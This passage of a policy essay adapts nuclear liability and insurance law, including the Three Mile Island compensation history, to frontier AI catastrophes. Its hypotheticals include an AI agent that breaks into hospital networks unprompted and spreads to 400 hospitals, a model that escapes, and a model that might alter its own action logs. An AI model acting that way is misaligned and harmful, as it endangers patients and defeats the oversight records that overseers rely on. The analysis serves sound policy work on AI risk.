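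Requiring both an event and a large loss would exclude harmless misbehavior by a model and large business losses that merely involve AI. The law would also need to address precautions. If a developer announced that a model had escaped and hospitals shut down their networks to protect themselves, the losses could be enormous even if the model never reached a hospital. The draft would cover these losses if "damage" included the cost of reasonable precautions. Otherwise, Congress would recreate the problem the NRC faced after Three Mile Island.

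Trout's definition is broader than the draft's because it includes near misses. Three Mile Island might have qualified under a nuclear version of that definition, and OpenAI's accidental break-in at Hugging Face might qualify as a CAIO. Including such events would help the few people they hurt, but it would make the trigger much less predictable, since experts would have to agree on how close the event came to disaster. It may be better to require developers to report near misses and let insurers raise those developers' premiums, without changing anyone's defenses in court.

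### A cyberattack, a pathogen and a slow harm

Suppose the freight company's agent spreads from the first hospital to 400 others in six hours. Patients die, and more than a million people lose access to hospital care for a day. The draft works well here because the agent entered computers without permission, and officials could count the closed hospitals within days, long before anyone knew the total cost.

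It is harder to decide whether a hospital should recover less compensation because of its own carelessness. A reactor's neighbors can do almost nothing to prevent an accident, so ignoring their conduct has little effect on safety, but a hospital can repair known security flaws. If the law waived every defense based on the victim's conduct, a hospital that had ignored a warning for a year would recover as much as one that had acted on it. Congress could waive these defenses against patients and keep them against businesses such as hospitals.

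Foreign hackers might also have directed the agent. The draft applies regardless of who gave the orders or why, and Merck's dispute with its insurers over whether NotPetya was an act of war suggests that it should. They settled more than six years after the attack. A large drug company could survive that wait, but a family that had lost its main earner might not.

An AI-assisted pathogen would be a harder test of the draft. Suppose a small group uses a model to make a virus more contagious and 2,000 people die. The harm would be obvious, but investigators might need months to learn that somebody released the virus deliberately, and longer to find the computers the group used. Under the nuclear default, an agency could run out of time before it had any evidence about AI, so the draft lets victims apply again.

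"Substantial help" would also cause arguments. The group might have used the model to translate a published paper, which an ordinary translator could have done, or to work out why an experiment kept failing. Counting only help that the developer's own safety policy prohibits would reward developers with permissive policies. A government list of prohibited assistance would be fairer, but a detailed list could guide an attacker. Officials might therefore have to keep parts of it secret, which would make the trigger harder for insurers to price.

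The draft would not cover slow harm spread across many people. Suppose a chatbot with 100 million users gives slightly wrong advice about a common medicine for two years, and one user in 100 loses $1,000 in wages and medical bills. The total is $1 billion, twice the threshold, but the chatbot has not escaped, broken into anything or helped with an attack. The disaster also has no clear date. Nuclear rules allow several related occurrences to count as one event, and the NRC treated six weeks of releases at Three Mile Island that way. Treating two years of conversations with several versions of a model as one event would be much harder to justify.

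Leaving this case to product liability law seems right. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout limits strict and exclusive liability to a narrow set of "non-product catastrophic accidents", which presumably excludes this case too. Even with a declaration, few of these users would hire a lawyer over $1,000, and each would still have to prove that the advice caused the loss.

### Proving that a model caused the harm

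People can prove that they were exposed to radiation and still fail to prove that it injured them. In *Cotroneo v. Shaw Environment & Infrastructure* (2011), which Arceneaux and colleagues describe, people who had cleaned up radioactive material showed that it had exposed them to radiation, but they lost because they could not rule out other plausible causes of their injuries. Declaring an extraordinary nuclear occurrence (ENO) would not have changed that, since victims must still prove causation.

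A cyberattack creates almost the opposite problem. The family of a patient who died when a ventilator shut down knows what happened at the hospital, but not who or what started it. They would have to show that an AI agent was involved, whose model it ran on, and that the patient would have survived if the agent hadn't acted. The dispatcher, the freight company, the business that built the agent and the developer might each hold part of the evidence. Kierans and colleagues consider nuclear power the closest parallel to frontier AI among the industries they examine, but concede that the sources of catastrophic AI risk can seem unclear by comparison.

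When a criminal uses a model in an attack, it is also hard to prove that the model made a difference. If several frontier models would have given the same help, each developer could argue that the criminal would have used a competitor's. Every developer could then escape liability, even though the attack might have been impossible without a frontier model. It would be better to compare what the criminal achieved with what the criminal could have done without any frontier model.

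### Records and presumptions

Congress could require developers and deployers to log what their agents do outside their own systems. For each action, the log might include the time, model version, customer account, instruction and computer contacted. In the hospital case, this would show whether the dispatcher had approved the break-in or the agent had chosen it unprompted. Companies would have to keep these records for considerably longer than three years, because a three-year deadline that starts when a victim discovers the cause is useless if the records no longer exist.

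Such records would contain medical details, trade secrets and private messages, and their theft could cause a different kind of disaster. Recording agents' actions but not every conversation would reduce this danger, as would encrypting the logs and releasing the relevant ones only after a court order or a declaration. Companies should also send copies to an independent custodian, because a model that can break into a hospital may be able to alter its own logs. None of these measures helps when an attacker runs a downloaded model on a private computer.

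A legal presumption could fill some of the gaps. Arceneaux and colleagues mention proposals to make the defendant disprove causation once a victim presents all the evidence they can reasonably obtain. An AI law could apply this rule after a declaration. If a victim showed that a developer's model had been active in the hospital's network shortly before the shutdown, the court would presume that the model caused it. The developer could use its logs to prove otherwise, so it would have a strong reason to keep good ones.

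Presumptions can also make a company pay for harm it did not cause. Hospital computers often fail for ordinary reasons, and a loose rule could turn every failure around the time of an AI incident into a claim against the developer. In 1990, a presidential commission on nuclear accidents rejected a looser standard of proof for a similar reason. So many Americans develop cancer that the industry would have paid for many cases unrelated to radiation. An AI presumption should therefore apply only when evidence shows that a particular model was running in the affected system. It should not penalize a developer for missing logs it could not have kept, as when someone downloads a model and runs it on their own computers.

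The commission preferred to pay victims according to the probability that radiation had caused their illness, and to pay nothing below a minimum probability. Government scientists had prepared tables for estimating this probability from factors such as a person's dose, age and type of cancer. Congress held hearings on the report but took no further action, so most victims would still have to prove that radiation was more likely than not the cause.

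This approach could suit an attack with a pathogen. Suppose experts think that a group with certain skills would have had a 10% chance of success without a frontier model and a 25% chance with one. The share of the risk attributable to the model would be

(25% − 10%) / 25% = 60%

A family with a $1 million loss would receive $600,000. If the model had raised the chance only from 10% to 12%, the share would be about 17%, and the family would receive about $170,000 or nothing, depending on the minimum. The weakness of this approach is that these probabilities are hard to estimate. Researchers can test how much a model helps volunteers with related tasks, but they cannot know how closely the volunteers resemble a particular group of attackers.

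The agency that declared an AI catastrophe could also investigate whose model was involved, sparing thousands of families the cost of doing so themselves. But the developer it named should be able to challenge that finding in court, even though the NRC's decisions on extraordinary nuclear occurrences are final. After a reactor accident, everyone already knows which plant released the radiation, so the NRC's declaration does not single out a defendant. An AI agency that named a developer would be deciding much of the lawsuit. Its declaration that a catastrophe had occurred could still be final, so that families would know early on whether they had to prove negligence.

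## Compulsory insurance as the first layer

Victims who win their cases collect first from a private insurance policy. The statute, as reproduced by OpenJurist, requires the licensee of a large reactor to carry "the maximum amount of liability insurance available from private sources". Insurers, not Congress, therefore set the amount by deciding how much they will risk on reasonable terms. Arceneaux and colleagues consider this requirement essential to the steady supply of nuclear insurance, because insurers know that licensees must buy whatever coverage they offer. But it also makes the size of the first layer depend on how much risk insurers will accept, which has little to do with how much damage a reactor could cause.

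The compulsory insurance layer provides $500 million, only about 3% of what the nuclear industry would pay for one accident. A better reason to copy it for AI than the money it provides is that an insurer with its own money at stake might make developers more careful.

### A pool of insurers

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) sells all of this cover. It descends from a pool that insurers formed in the 1950s, with encouragement from Congress, to spread a small number of very large risks over many companies. ANI issues the policies and handles the claims, but its members provide the money. Each member agrees to pay a fixed share of any loss in return for a matching share of the premiums, and none has to pay for a member that defaults. The pool initially offered $60 million per site, when insurers had never put together more than $15 million for any other American industry.

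In 2019 ANI had 23 members. According to Arceneaux and colleagues, these members kept 66% of the risk under each policy, passed 27.1% to an insurer owned by the utilities, and passed the rest to insurers around the world. The nuclear industry would therefore have covered more than a quarter of any loss in the "private insurance" layer itself. The government also supports this layer by reinsuring ANI through the federal terrorism insurance program, which allows ANI to cover terrorist attacks. Without that program, ANI would probably offer one terrorism limit shared by all the country's reactors, instead of a separate limit for each site.

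The limit has risen many times, but mostly because of inflation.

| Year | Limit per site | In 2019 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | $60 million | $546 million |
| 1979 | $160 million | $563 million |
| 1988 | $200 million | $432 million |
| 2003 | $300 million | $417 million |
| 2010 | $375 million | $440 million |
| 2017 | $450 million | $450 million |

The later increase to $500 million was smaller than inflation since 2017, so the pool now offers less in real terms than it did in 1957. But it has been reliable. In the mid-1980s, when many American businesses could not buy liability insurance at almost any price, ANI kept selling it. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, several members left over the risk of terrorism at nuclear plants, but the others raised the limit by half in 2003.

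The limit applies to the whole life of the policy, which normally runs from the start of operations until after the plant has closed. Legal costs also count against the limit. ANI has generally restored the full limit after paying claims, but it does not have to.

### What a site pays

There have been too few nuclear accidents for ANI to calculate premiums from past losses, so its underwriters rely on judgment. They consider the reactor's type, use, size, containment and location. Size and location usually affect the premium most, because a large reactor near a city could harm more people and more valuable property. ANI then applies a credit or charge based on how the plant's operating record, including its radioactive releases and regulatory performance, compares with those of the other reactors it insures.

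The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the average for all sites was about $1.5 million. The single-reactor premium is 0.22% of the $500 million limit. Before expenses and refunds, insurers would break even at that premium if they paid the full limit about once every 450 years at each site.

ANI refunds much of the money if claims stay low. About three quarters of each premium goes into a reserve that can pay only for claims and the cost of handling them. After ten years, ANI returns part of that reserve, depending on the whole industry's claims. In 2018 it returned about 92% of the reserve premiums from 2008. For a licensee that had paid $1 million, the refund would have been about

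$1,000,000 × 0.75 × 0.92 = $690,000

Licensees got back much less in other years, including only 21.5% of their reserve premiums from 1989. From 1957 to 2008, ANI returned $782 million, about 62% of the reserve.

This is a sensible way to price a danger that nobody can measure. Insurers charge enough to protect themselves in case they underestimate the risk, and refund money if they overestimate it. But the refund depends on the whole industry's record, so a plant that improves its own safety shares the benefit with dozens of other sites.

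The premium also gives plant managers only a weak reason to be careful. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells electricity at $45 per megawatt-hour earns $1.08 million in a day, about as much as it pays for a year of this insurance. Managers cannot move or shrink the reactor to lower the premium, so they can influence only part of it. If ANI makes reactors safer, it probably does so mainly through its inspections.

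### Insurers as inspectors

Engineers at American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) follow a plant from design through construction and operation. According to ANI's *Engineering for Safety*, they inspect sites, collect information for setting premiums and recommend ways to make accidents less likely or less harmful. ANI explains elsewhere that they also examine unusual events and planned changes to a plant. Their visits supplement those of the NRC and of the industry's own inspection body. An interview with an ANI engineer in WTW's *Evaluating risk for advanced nuclear* (2026) introduces this kind of review as something that "quietly determines whether projects move forward". WTW is an insurance broker with nuclear clients, so it may overstate the point. Still, a licensee would find it hard to ignore advice from the only company that can sell it the insurance it must have.

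The members have less incentive to pay for thorough inspections than one might expect from the $500 million. If the 23 members in 2019 had split their 66% share of a $450 million loss equally, each would have paid about $13 million. Their combined surplus, the money they held beyond what they expected to owe, was more than $300 billion.

Insurance can also make accidents more likely, because a company that has passed a loss on to its insurer has less reason to prevent it. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers can counter it by charging careless companies more, leaving them to pay part of each loss, monitoring them or refusing to cover them. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that whether these efforts outweigh the moral hazard depends partly on how careful the company was to begin with. An insurer can do little to make a company more careful if customers already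 punish it for a bad product, but can do a lot if the company is racing its rivals, underestimates rare dangers or could never pay for the damage.

For example, the hypothetical AI company worth $10 billion could not pay $90 billion of the damage from a $100 billion disaster. Insurance can hardly make the company care less about that $90 billion, but an insurer that had to pay some of it would want the company to care more. Trout therefore sees the most promise in insurance against catastrophes that harm outsiders.

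Nuclear power is one of the main precedents for this argument. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that insurers in the 1970s expected a serious incident about once in every 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report of the time estimated one in every 20,000. A fleet of 100 reactors would have an incident every four years at the insurers' rate and every 200 years at the government's. The insurers' estimate proved to be the right order of magnitude. This is good evidence that people with money at stake can judge a danger reasonably well without much data, although the comparison depends on which incidents count as serious.

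Trout also credits insurers with a substantial part of the more than tenfold fall in critical safety incidents at American reactors. That is harder to establish because the NRC and the industry's own inspectors were working on the same plants, and the trend alone cannot show how much each contributed.

### What AI developers can buy

No equivalent of ANI exists for frontier developers, and the cover they can buy is small. According to Allen's CSIS paper, OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, less than the licensee of a single reactor site must carry. Specialist AI insurers offer at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, five times OpenAI's reported limit, to settle a copyright case that involved no deaths or property damage, and is paying it from its own funds. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that arranged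 OpenAI's policy, said the insurance industry does not yet have enough capacity for frontier model providers.

Insurers are preparing to remove AI from ordinary business policies. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and states have approved most of the requests. W. R. Berkley proposed one of the broadest exclusions, for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a business could lose cover for a claim just because the plaintiff alleged that AI was involved.

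Insurers that get approval for an exclusion don't have to use it, however. AIG obtained permission to exclude AI but says it has no current plans to do so. Allen also cites a chart of 14 AI risks and eight types of business insurance, in which 90 of the 112 combinations are marked as excluded. This count exaggerates the problem because it includes combinations that no one would expect to be covered, such as a patent dispute under an employment policy. The risks that businesses can still insure include injuries and physical damage from defective AI, which matter most to the families in the hospital example.

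Many insurance policies neither cover nor exclude AI losses explicitly. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 types of AI threat with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions. It finds that insurers explicitly cover some losses and exclude others, and that older policies may cover still others by accident. Insurers call this accidental cover "silent". They collect no premium for it and may not know how much of it they have.

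Large developers can also use a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. Google and Microsoft already use captives for some risks, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered them. A captive can help a company set money aside, but the money still comes from the parent, and no outsider has a reason to inspect the developer's work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* therefore recommends barring developers from meeting an insurance requirement with a captive that serves only its owner. Congress would have to add this rule because Price-Anderson accepts self-insurance as a form of primary protection, although all large reactor licensees use ANI's policies.

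### The tests that generative AI fails

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that the actuary Baruch Berliner published in 1982. The Geneva Association (2026), a think tank for the insurance industry, applied them to generative AI. Three problems stand out in the Geneva Association's summary:

- **The largest possible loss is too big.** Faulty or malicious code could disrupt services for many customers at once. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models for more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could produce thousands of claims.
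- **The average loss is too large and hard to estimate.** Allen's examples of AI losses range from 812 Canadian dollars, which Air Canada lost over its chatbot's mistake, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.
- **Insurers know too little about their customers.** A business may become careless once it has cover, and the businesses with the riskiest systems have the most reason to buy it. Insurers struggle to check which systems a customer uses or how well it controls them.

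Five of the other six criteria present lesser difficulties, such as unsettled law and premiums that small businesses cannot afford. The Geneva Association calls its ratings subjective and offers them as a basis for discussion. The ratings apply to generative AI in general, including chatbots in shops and offices, whereas a nuclear-style law would cover a few developers and very rare events. Inspecting five developers would be much easier than inspecting 50,000 of their customers, but the largest possible loss would be far greater.

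Nuclear power has some of the same problems. A severe accident could cost far more than insurers would pay, and insurers have never had a useful record of losses. ANI can still sell policies because the policy limit caps its loss at each site, its inspectors learn about the plants, and channeling keeps one accident from triggering separate policies for every supplier.

An insurer could lose more from an AI accident than the limit on the developer's policy. If a faulty model shut down 400 hospitals, the same insurer might owe money to the developer, the hospitals and the businesses whose agents ran on the model. Nuclear insurance avoids this because ordinary policies exclude nuclear accidents. The AI exclusions that worry Allen could serve the same purpose if a developer's policy replaced the cover they removed, but at the moment nothing replaces it. Exclusions would also be harder to apply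 to AI, because a hospital may not know for weeks whether an AI agent shut down its computers, whereas a homeowner can tell whether radiation has contaminated a house.

In an abstract that Robinette reproduces, the legal scholar Mark Geistfeld argues that strict liability for AI would make people pay twice for the same protection, once for their own health insurance and again, through higher prices, for the AI company's liability insurance. If the second cost exceeded the benefit of safer products, strict liability would hurt the people it was supposed to help. This is a serious objection to strict liability for everyday AI injuries, but a weaker one for disasters too large for the victims' own insurers to cover or for harm their policies exclude.

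### Models that change faster than the data

Insurers usually start with low limits and raise them as claims teach them what to expect. Trout and colleagues doubt that this will work for AI agents, because the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate it would double nine times in three years, an increase of

2⁹ = 512 times

A claims record from three years ago would therefore cover agents that handled much shorter tasks and probably had fewer chances to do expensive damage. ANI can wait ten years before deciding on a refund because reactors change slowly, but an AI insurer that waited as long would reward developers for the behavior of models that nobody had used for years.

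Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine adds in the Geneva Association's report that continual change makes it hard to choose when to assess a model. General-purpose models also answer such a wide range of questions that an insurer cannot anticipate every way they might cause a loss, even if the customer uses them for one specialized task.

Trout accepts that rapid change is a problem but considers the complaint about missing data misleading. Every new risk lacks a claims history, and AI is easier to test than a reactor. Experts can attack a working model to see how it fails, which is cheaper and safer than trying to cause an accident at a nuclear plant. Insurers could repeat these tests for each new model and adjust the premium without waiting for accidents.

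Insurers would learn more from the tests about a model's weaknesses than about the cost of a catastrophe. A laboratory test can show that an agent is able to break into a hospital's network, but not how often it would do so or how many patients would die. Even so, insurers could charge more for widely used models, as they do for large reactors. Trout argues that such crude prices would discourage developers from expanding recklessly. But these prices would not reward a developer for making a model safer if its size stayed the same, so the case for insurance as a safety measure again rests mostly on inspections and conditions of cover.

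Trout and colleagues think businesses that use AI could buy billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if insurers pool their incident data, agree on standards and study how failures might spread. That is ambitious given today's limits of $25 million to $50 million. The cover would not extend to the worst disasters, for which Trout and colleagues want separate institutions.

### Whether insurers need help

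In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) expect the market to solve the problem without special help, as it did for cyberattacks. Cyber insurance is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. Early evidence supports their claim that silent cover already pays for some AI losses. In a survey described in Gallagher's *AI liability not so silent*, a fifth of respondents reported AI-related losses or claims among insured businesses. Just over half of these losses were fully covered, 44% were partly covered and 3% were uninsured.

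But insurers may soon rewrite the policies those figures describe, and Allen estimates that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. The comparison is also of little use for judging catastrophes. The NotPetya cyberattack cost about $10 billion worldwide, and Trout expects that insurers who recognize that AI could cause something much worse will exclude it from coverage. Abraham and Sharkey recommend considering different types of AI liability separately, which seems wise here. They are probably right about a shop's chatbot, but a healthy market for insuring chatbots would not provide $100 billion after a disaster.

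In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) raise a different objection. Partly because of the history of cyber insurance, they doubt that insurers will set prices that lead AI companies to reduce the danger. Both objections could be correct. Insurers might sell plenty of AI cover without improving safety. Abraham also wrote a critique of regulation by insurance with Schwarcz in 2022.

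Trout, replying to Schwarcz and Wolff, concedes some of their evidence. Cyber insurers long relied on annual questionnaires that customers filled in themselves. After some attacks, lawyers supplied by insurers stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, because a written report might become evidence of negligence. This reduced the insurers' potential payouts, but the company learned less about how to prevent another attack.

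Trout answers that cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and require basic protections, such as a second proof of identity at login. The problem with lawyers is harder to fix, and Trout would change the law so that victims did not have to prove negligence. Hiding evidence of negligence would then save an insurer much less, and preventing accidents would become a better use of its money. Trout's example is workers' compensation. States made employers responsible for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945.

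The factory example supports clear liability better than it supports insurance against catastrophes. Factories had so many injuries that an inspector could see within a year or two whether a new machine guard worked. An insurer of frontier AI might go for decades without a catastrophe, and could not easily tell whether its inspections had prevented one or the developers had been lucky. Reactors are the closer comparison, but the evidence that insurers made them safer is suggestive at best.

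The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025) argues that insurance probably will not work without liability. An insurer has no financial reason to prevent harm that its customer would never have to pay for. Compulsory insurance would therefore do little for the hospital families if they had no realistic chance of winning a lawsuit.

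Schwarcz and Wolff's objection is strongest where many insurers compete. An insurer that demands expensive precautions may lose customers to one that asks only for a completed form. ANI does not face this problem because licensees have no other insurer to turn to. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* therefore recommends a narrow requirement, under which a single specialist insurer would cover a few major developers for catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Preferably, the developers would own that insurer together. A broad requirement to buy any AI insurance from any insurer would be worse, because developers could meet it with cheap policies for routine claims.

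A single insurer could also overcharge developers or make unreasonable demands of them. Refunds like ANI's would limit overcharging, and developers would need a way to challenge unreasonable demands.

### How much to require

The rule that licensees must buy as much coverage as private insurers offer would work badly for AI at first, because if every insurer excluded AI catastrophes, a developer could comply by buying nothing. Nuclear insurers were ready to offer $60 million when Congress passed the Act, while AI insurers are still deciding whether to offer any coverage for a catastrophe.

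Congress could set a minimum instead. A minimum far above what insurers could supply would in effect ban frontier AI development. A minimum of $500 million might be realistic, because it is less than twice OpenAI's reported cover and insurers already pool that much for a reactor site. Congress could then require developers to buy more as insurers offered more.

Insurers might still refuse to form a pool. Trout suggests that the government could then more or less force them into one, but admits that this would mean higher premiums and more hostile relations with developers. The threat might be enough to make insurers or developers set up something better themselves. Congress should also adjust the minimum for inflation, which it never did for nuclear sites. Despite six decades of increases, ANI's limit in 2017 was about 18% lower in real terms than when it started.

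## How victims were compensated after Three Mile Island

Nuclear liability insurers have faced only one major reactor accident in the United States. On March 28, 1979, equipment failed at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and the operators could not tell what was happening inside the reactor. It lost cooling water, part of its fuel melted, and a small amount of radioactive material escaped, according to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. Two days later, the governor advised pregnant women and families with preschool children living within five miles of the plant to leave. *Legal History of Three Mile Island*, from the watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert, reports that this advice covered about 5,000 people and that more than 140,000 left.

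Families covered by the evacuation advice could get money within days. Most other people with economic losses waited for a settlement in 1981. Some people who claimed injuries settled by 1985, but about 2,000 others stayed in court until 2002 and lost.

### Checks for evacuees

Two insurance pools, with about 250 member companies in total, covered the plant. They had drawn up an emergency plan soon after 1957 but had never used it. On Saturday morning, less than 24 hours after the governor's announcement, their adjusters were giving out money at an evacuation center in a Hershey sports arena, and they opened an office in Harrisburg the same day. State Insurance Commissioner Harvey Bartle told a Pennsylvania House of Representatives hearing that September (*Three Mile Island Hearing*, 1979) that officials found the pools a larger office on Sunday and asked local banks on Monday to honor the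 insurers' checks.

A family with one child could get $90 a day for a motel, and a child staying with relatives qualified for $10 a day. At first the adjusters mostly took people's word about where they lived and whether they were pregnant. Bartle assumed that some people received money they were not entitled to, but thought detailed investigations would have made quick payment impossible. After a few days the adjusters began asking for proof of identity and address. Evacuees later returned about $6,000 they had not needed.

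The insurers then invited the same families to claim lost wages, and paid more than 600 individuals and families for them, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. By August 10 the pools had paid 3,751 claims for relocation and wages, worth $1,298,324, or about $346 each. The insurers could afford to trust claimants because, even if one claim in ten had been false, they would have lost only about $130,000.

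The insurers were stricter about the five-mile limit. Their first map contained an error that took two or three days to correct, and many local governments had no map at all. One state representative complained that some people had left because they thought they lived inside the zone, then learned that the line stopped at a neighbor's house. By late June the insurers had rejected 513 claims for evacuation expenses, although they later paid several.

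Businesses fared worse at first. By August, 113 businesses and 27 government bodies had filed claims, and the insurers had neither paid nor rejected any. A federal magistrate had ordered the insurers to make only emergency payments until the court approved a procedure for other claims.

### The 1981 settlement

The court combined the economic claims into one class action, a lawsuit on behalf of everyone with a similar loss. It covered people and businesses within 25 miles of the plant, an area 25 times as large as the evacuation zone. *Three Mile Island Litigation*, by the class's lead lawyers, Berger Montague, puts the settlement at $25 million. According to Three Mile Island Alert, $20 million of this went to more than 15,000 claims for economic loss, an average of at most about $1,300 per claim.

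The other $5 million created a public health fund. The settlement was dated February 17, 1981, and became final on November 9, according to the fund's report to the court (Three Mile Island Public Health Fund, 1984). A later news report dates the $25 million settlement to 1985, but the fund's dates are more reliable because they come from the agreement itself.

The fund could pay for radiation monitoring, health research, public education and evacuation planning, but not for medical treatment. A federal judge had to approve every payment. Some of the health research also needed approval from either the insurers' lawyers or an independent scientist, so the insurers could not block it on their own. By 1984 the fund had commissioned a design for a better monitoring system and a survey of research on how low doses of radiation affect people.

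### Why other licensees owed nothing

According to the NRC, the plant's own liability insurance covered up to $140 million at the time of the accident. Some later accounts give $160 million because the insurance pools raised the limit a few months afterward. Assessments on other reactors could have added $335 million, and the federal government would have paid the last $85 million before the $560 million cap. Neither source was needed, because the insurers paid about $71 million in total, roughly half of the plant's own coverage.

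The known payments account for a little over half of the $71 million.

| Date | What the money was for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| By August 1979 | Evacuation expenses and lost wages | $1.3 million |
| 1981 | Economic losses within 25 miles | $20 million |
| 1981 | Public health fund | $5 million |
| By 1985 | Out-of-court injury settlements | More than $14 million |
| Through 2003 | Legal costs and any other payments | Up to about $31 million |

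The last figure is the total minus the others. The emergency payments were less than 2% of the $71 million, though some accounts describe that sum as mostly evacuation costs. Adding all of the $20 million for economic losses would raise the share to only about 30%.

The total also leaves out the largest loss, the reactor cleanup, which cost about $973 million and took around 12 years, according to Arceneaux and colleagues. The owner, General Public Utilities (GPU), had only $300 million of separate insurance for the plant. GPU sued the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, for $4 billion. They settled in January 1983 for rebates of up to $37 million on future purchases, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Three Mile Island suit resolved out of court* (1983). Channeling had prevented a dispute between the two companies over the neighbors' losses, but it did not stop GPU from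 suing over its own.

### Moving the injury claims to federal court

People who settled their injury claims early did best. Three Mile Island Alert's *A Chronology of Health Problems Related to Three Mile Island* reports that the plant's owners and builders had paid more than $14 million by 1985. Most of it went to a group of about 280 plaintiffs, who received an average of at most $44,000 each. The largest payment was for a child born with Down syndrome. GPU was trying to restart its undamaged reactor at the time, which may have made it more willing to settle.

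More than 2,000 other residents claimed that radiation had given them tumors. Some had sued in the early 1980s, and the companies moved the state cases to federal court. But the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, ruled in 1984 and 1986 that Price-Anderson did not give federal courts jurisdiction over such claims. The cases went back to state court, and most of the plaintiffs filed there in 1985 and 1986.

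In 1988, nine years after the accident, Congress overrode those rulings by creating the public liability action, which also covered past accidents. The companies then moved all the cases to the federal court for central Pennsylvania, ending the dispute over where to hear them.

The 1988 law also caused some plaintiffs to lose their claims. Forty-two people had sued in Mississippi because it allowed more time to file. The law applied Pennsylvania's two-year deadline instead, and the federal court dismissed their claims in 1993. If the NRC had declared the accident an extraordinary nuclear occurrence (ENO), the resulting waiver of filing deadlines might have saved those claims.

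### The evidence on radiation dose

Plaintiffs had to prove four things, as the Third Circuit's *In re TMI Litigation* (1999) explains:

- The plant released more radiation than federal rules allowed.
- The radiation reached them, though not necessarily at a prohibited level.
- They had suffered an injury.
- Radiation had caused it.

The plaintiffs could also seek punitive damages, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *In re TMI* (1995), so the companies might have had to pay a lot if they lost.

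The court planned to try the cases of 12 typical plaintiffs first, half chosen by each side, but ended up with ten. These plaintiffs argued that each had received at least 10 rem, more than 130 times the NRC's estimate of the highest dose any actual person had received. They had no measurements to support such doses, so their experts tried to infer the doses from damaged trees, residents' chromosomes, reports of a metallic taste, and cancer rates.

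Judge Sylvia Rambo of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania, who also supervised the health fund, held hearings in 1995 and 1996 on whether a jury should hear this evidence. Under *Daubert*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision, judges must exclude expert testimony that relies on unsound methods. Rambo thought most of the experts were well qualified but excluded most of their testimony as "scientifically unreliable" (*In Re TMI Litigation Consolidated Proceedings*, 1996).

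One of the experts, Douglas Crawford-Brown, concluded that some residents had received more than 100 rem. His conclusion depended on the other experts' findings about the trees, the chromosomes and the cancers, which he had assumed were correct without checking their work.

Steven Wing's evidence was stronger. Wing found that cancer rates had risen more in areas thought to lie in the path of the radiation than elsewhere, and Rambo admitted most of his study into evidence. But Wing had assumed that doses were high. He conceded that if they were as low as an earlier study by Columbia University researchers had estimated, he could not attribute the cancers to the accident. The study therefore could not prove that doses had been high.

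Almost no admissible evidence of dose was left, so Rambo granted summary judgment in 1996, and the ten plaintiffs lost without a trial. Rambo applied the same ruling to the roughly 2,000 others because they would need the same evidence. In 1999 the Third Circuit upheld the decision against the ten. It thought that Rambo should have admitted Wing's findings on lung cancer but that they would not have changed the result. It reversed the decision against everyone else because they had agreed to combine their cases for administrative purposes without giving up any claim.

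The reversal did little for the plaintiffs. In 2001 the appeals court ruled that the time for gathering evidence had ended, so they could not build a new case. Rambo ruled against them again, and the Third Circuit upheld that ruling in *In re TMI Cases Consolidated II* on December 3, 2002. The plaintiffs were "stuck with the record that was created before the close of discovery". The Nuclear Energy Institute dates the dismissal to December 2003, a year too late, though the NRC says the last litigation over the accident ended in 2003.

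Terry and Joanne Koller sued in 1986 because their daughter, born in August 1979, had deformed feet. She was 23 when the case ended. In the Associated Press article *For Three Mile Island plaintiffs, legal action is over, lawyers say*, her father said the family had known the case was "dead in the water" and had moved on.

### Quick payments and failed claims

The emergency payments deserve most of the praise they get, because insurers gave families cash over a weekend without requiring them to hire a lawyer or prove fault. But only a few thousand claims qualified, and the sums were small. Bartle told legislators that a little over a million dollars was not much compared with what a nuclear disaster could cost, and that private insurers could not pay for one that affected several states.

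The injury cases are harder to judge. The courts rejected the claims, but the rulings established only that the plaintiffs lacked reliable evidence of high doses. The industry argues that the courts were right because radiation harmed nobody, and the NRC's dose estimates and the Columbia study support this view. However, the Three Mile Island Public Health Fund's 1984 report noted that well-known studies had questioned whether the plant had enough radiation monitors and had put them in the right places. When a company monitors radiation poorly, requiring victims to prove their dose makes them bear the consequences.

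The plaintiffs' lawyers also contributed to the delay. They missed deadlines so often that the court set nearly a dozen schedules, and they submitted new reports from ten experts about eight months late. The judge excluded the late reports and fined some of the lawyers. A better-organized case would have ended sooner, though probably with the same result.

Legal costs have consumed much of the money in other nuclear cases too. According to Arceneaux and colleagues, American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) had paid claimants about $148 million by the end of 2018 and spent about $374 million investigating and defending claims. ANI argues that the courts, though expensive, expose claims with no basis in law or science. That may be true, but spending more than $2.50 on expenses for every dollar of compensation counts against settling injury claims in court.

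### AI harms that an adjuster could verify

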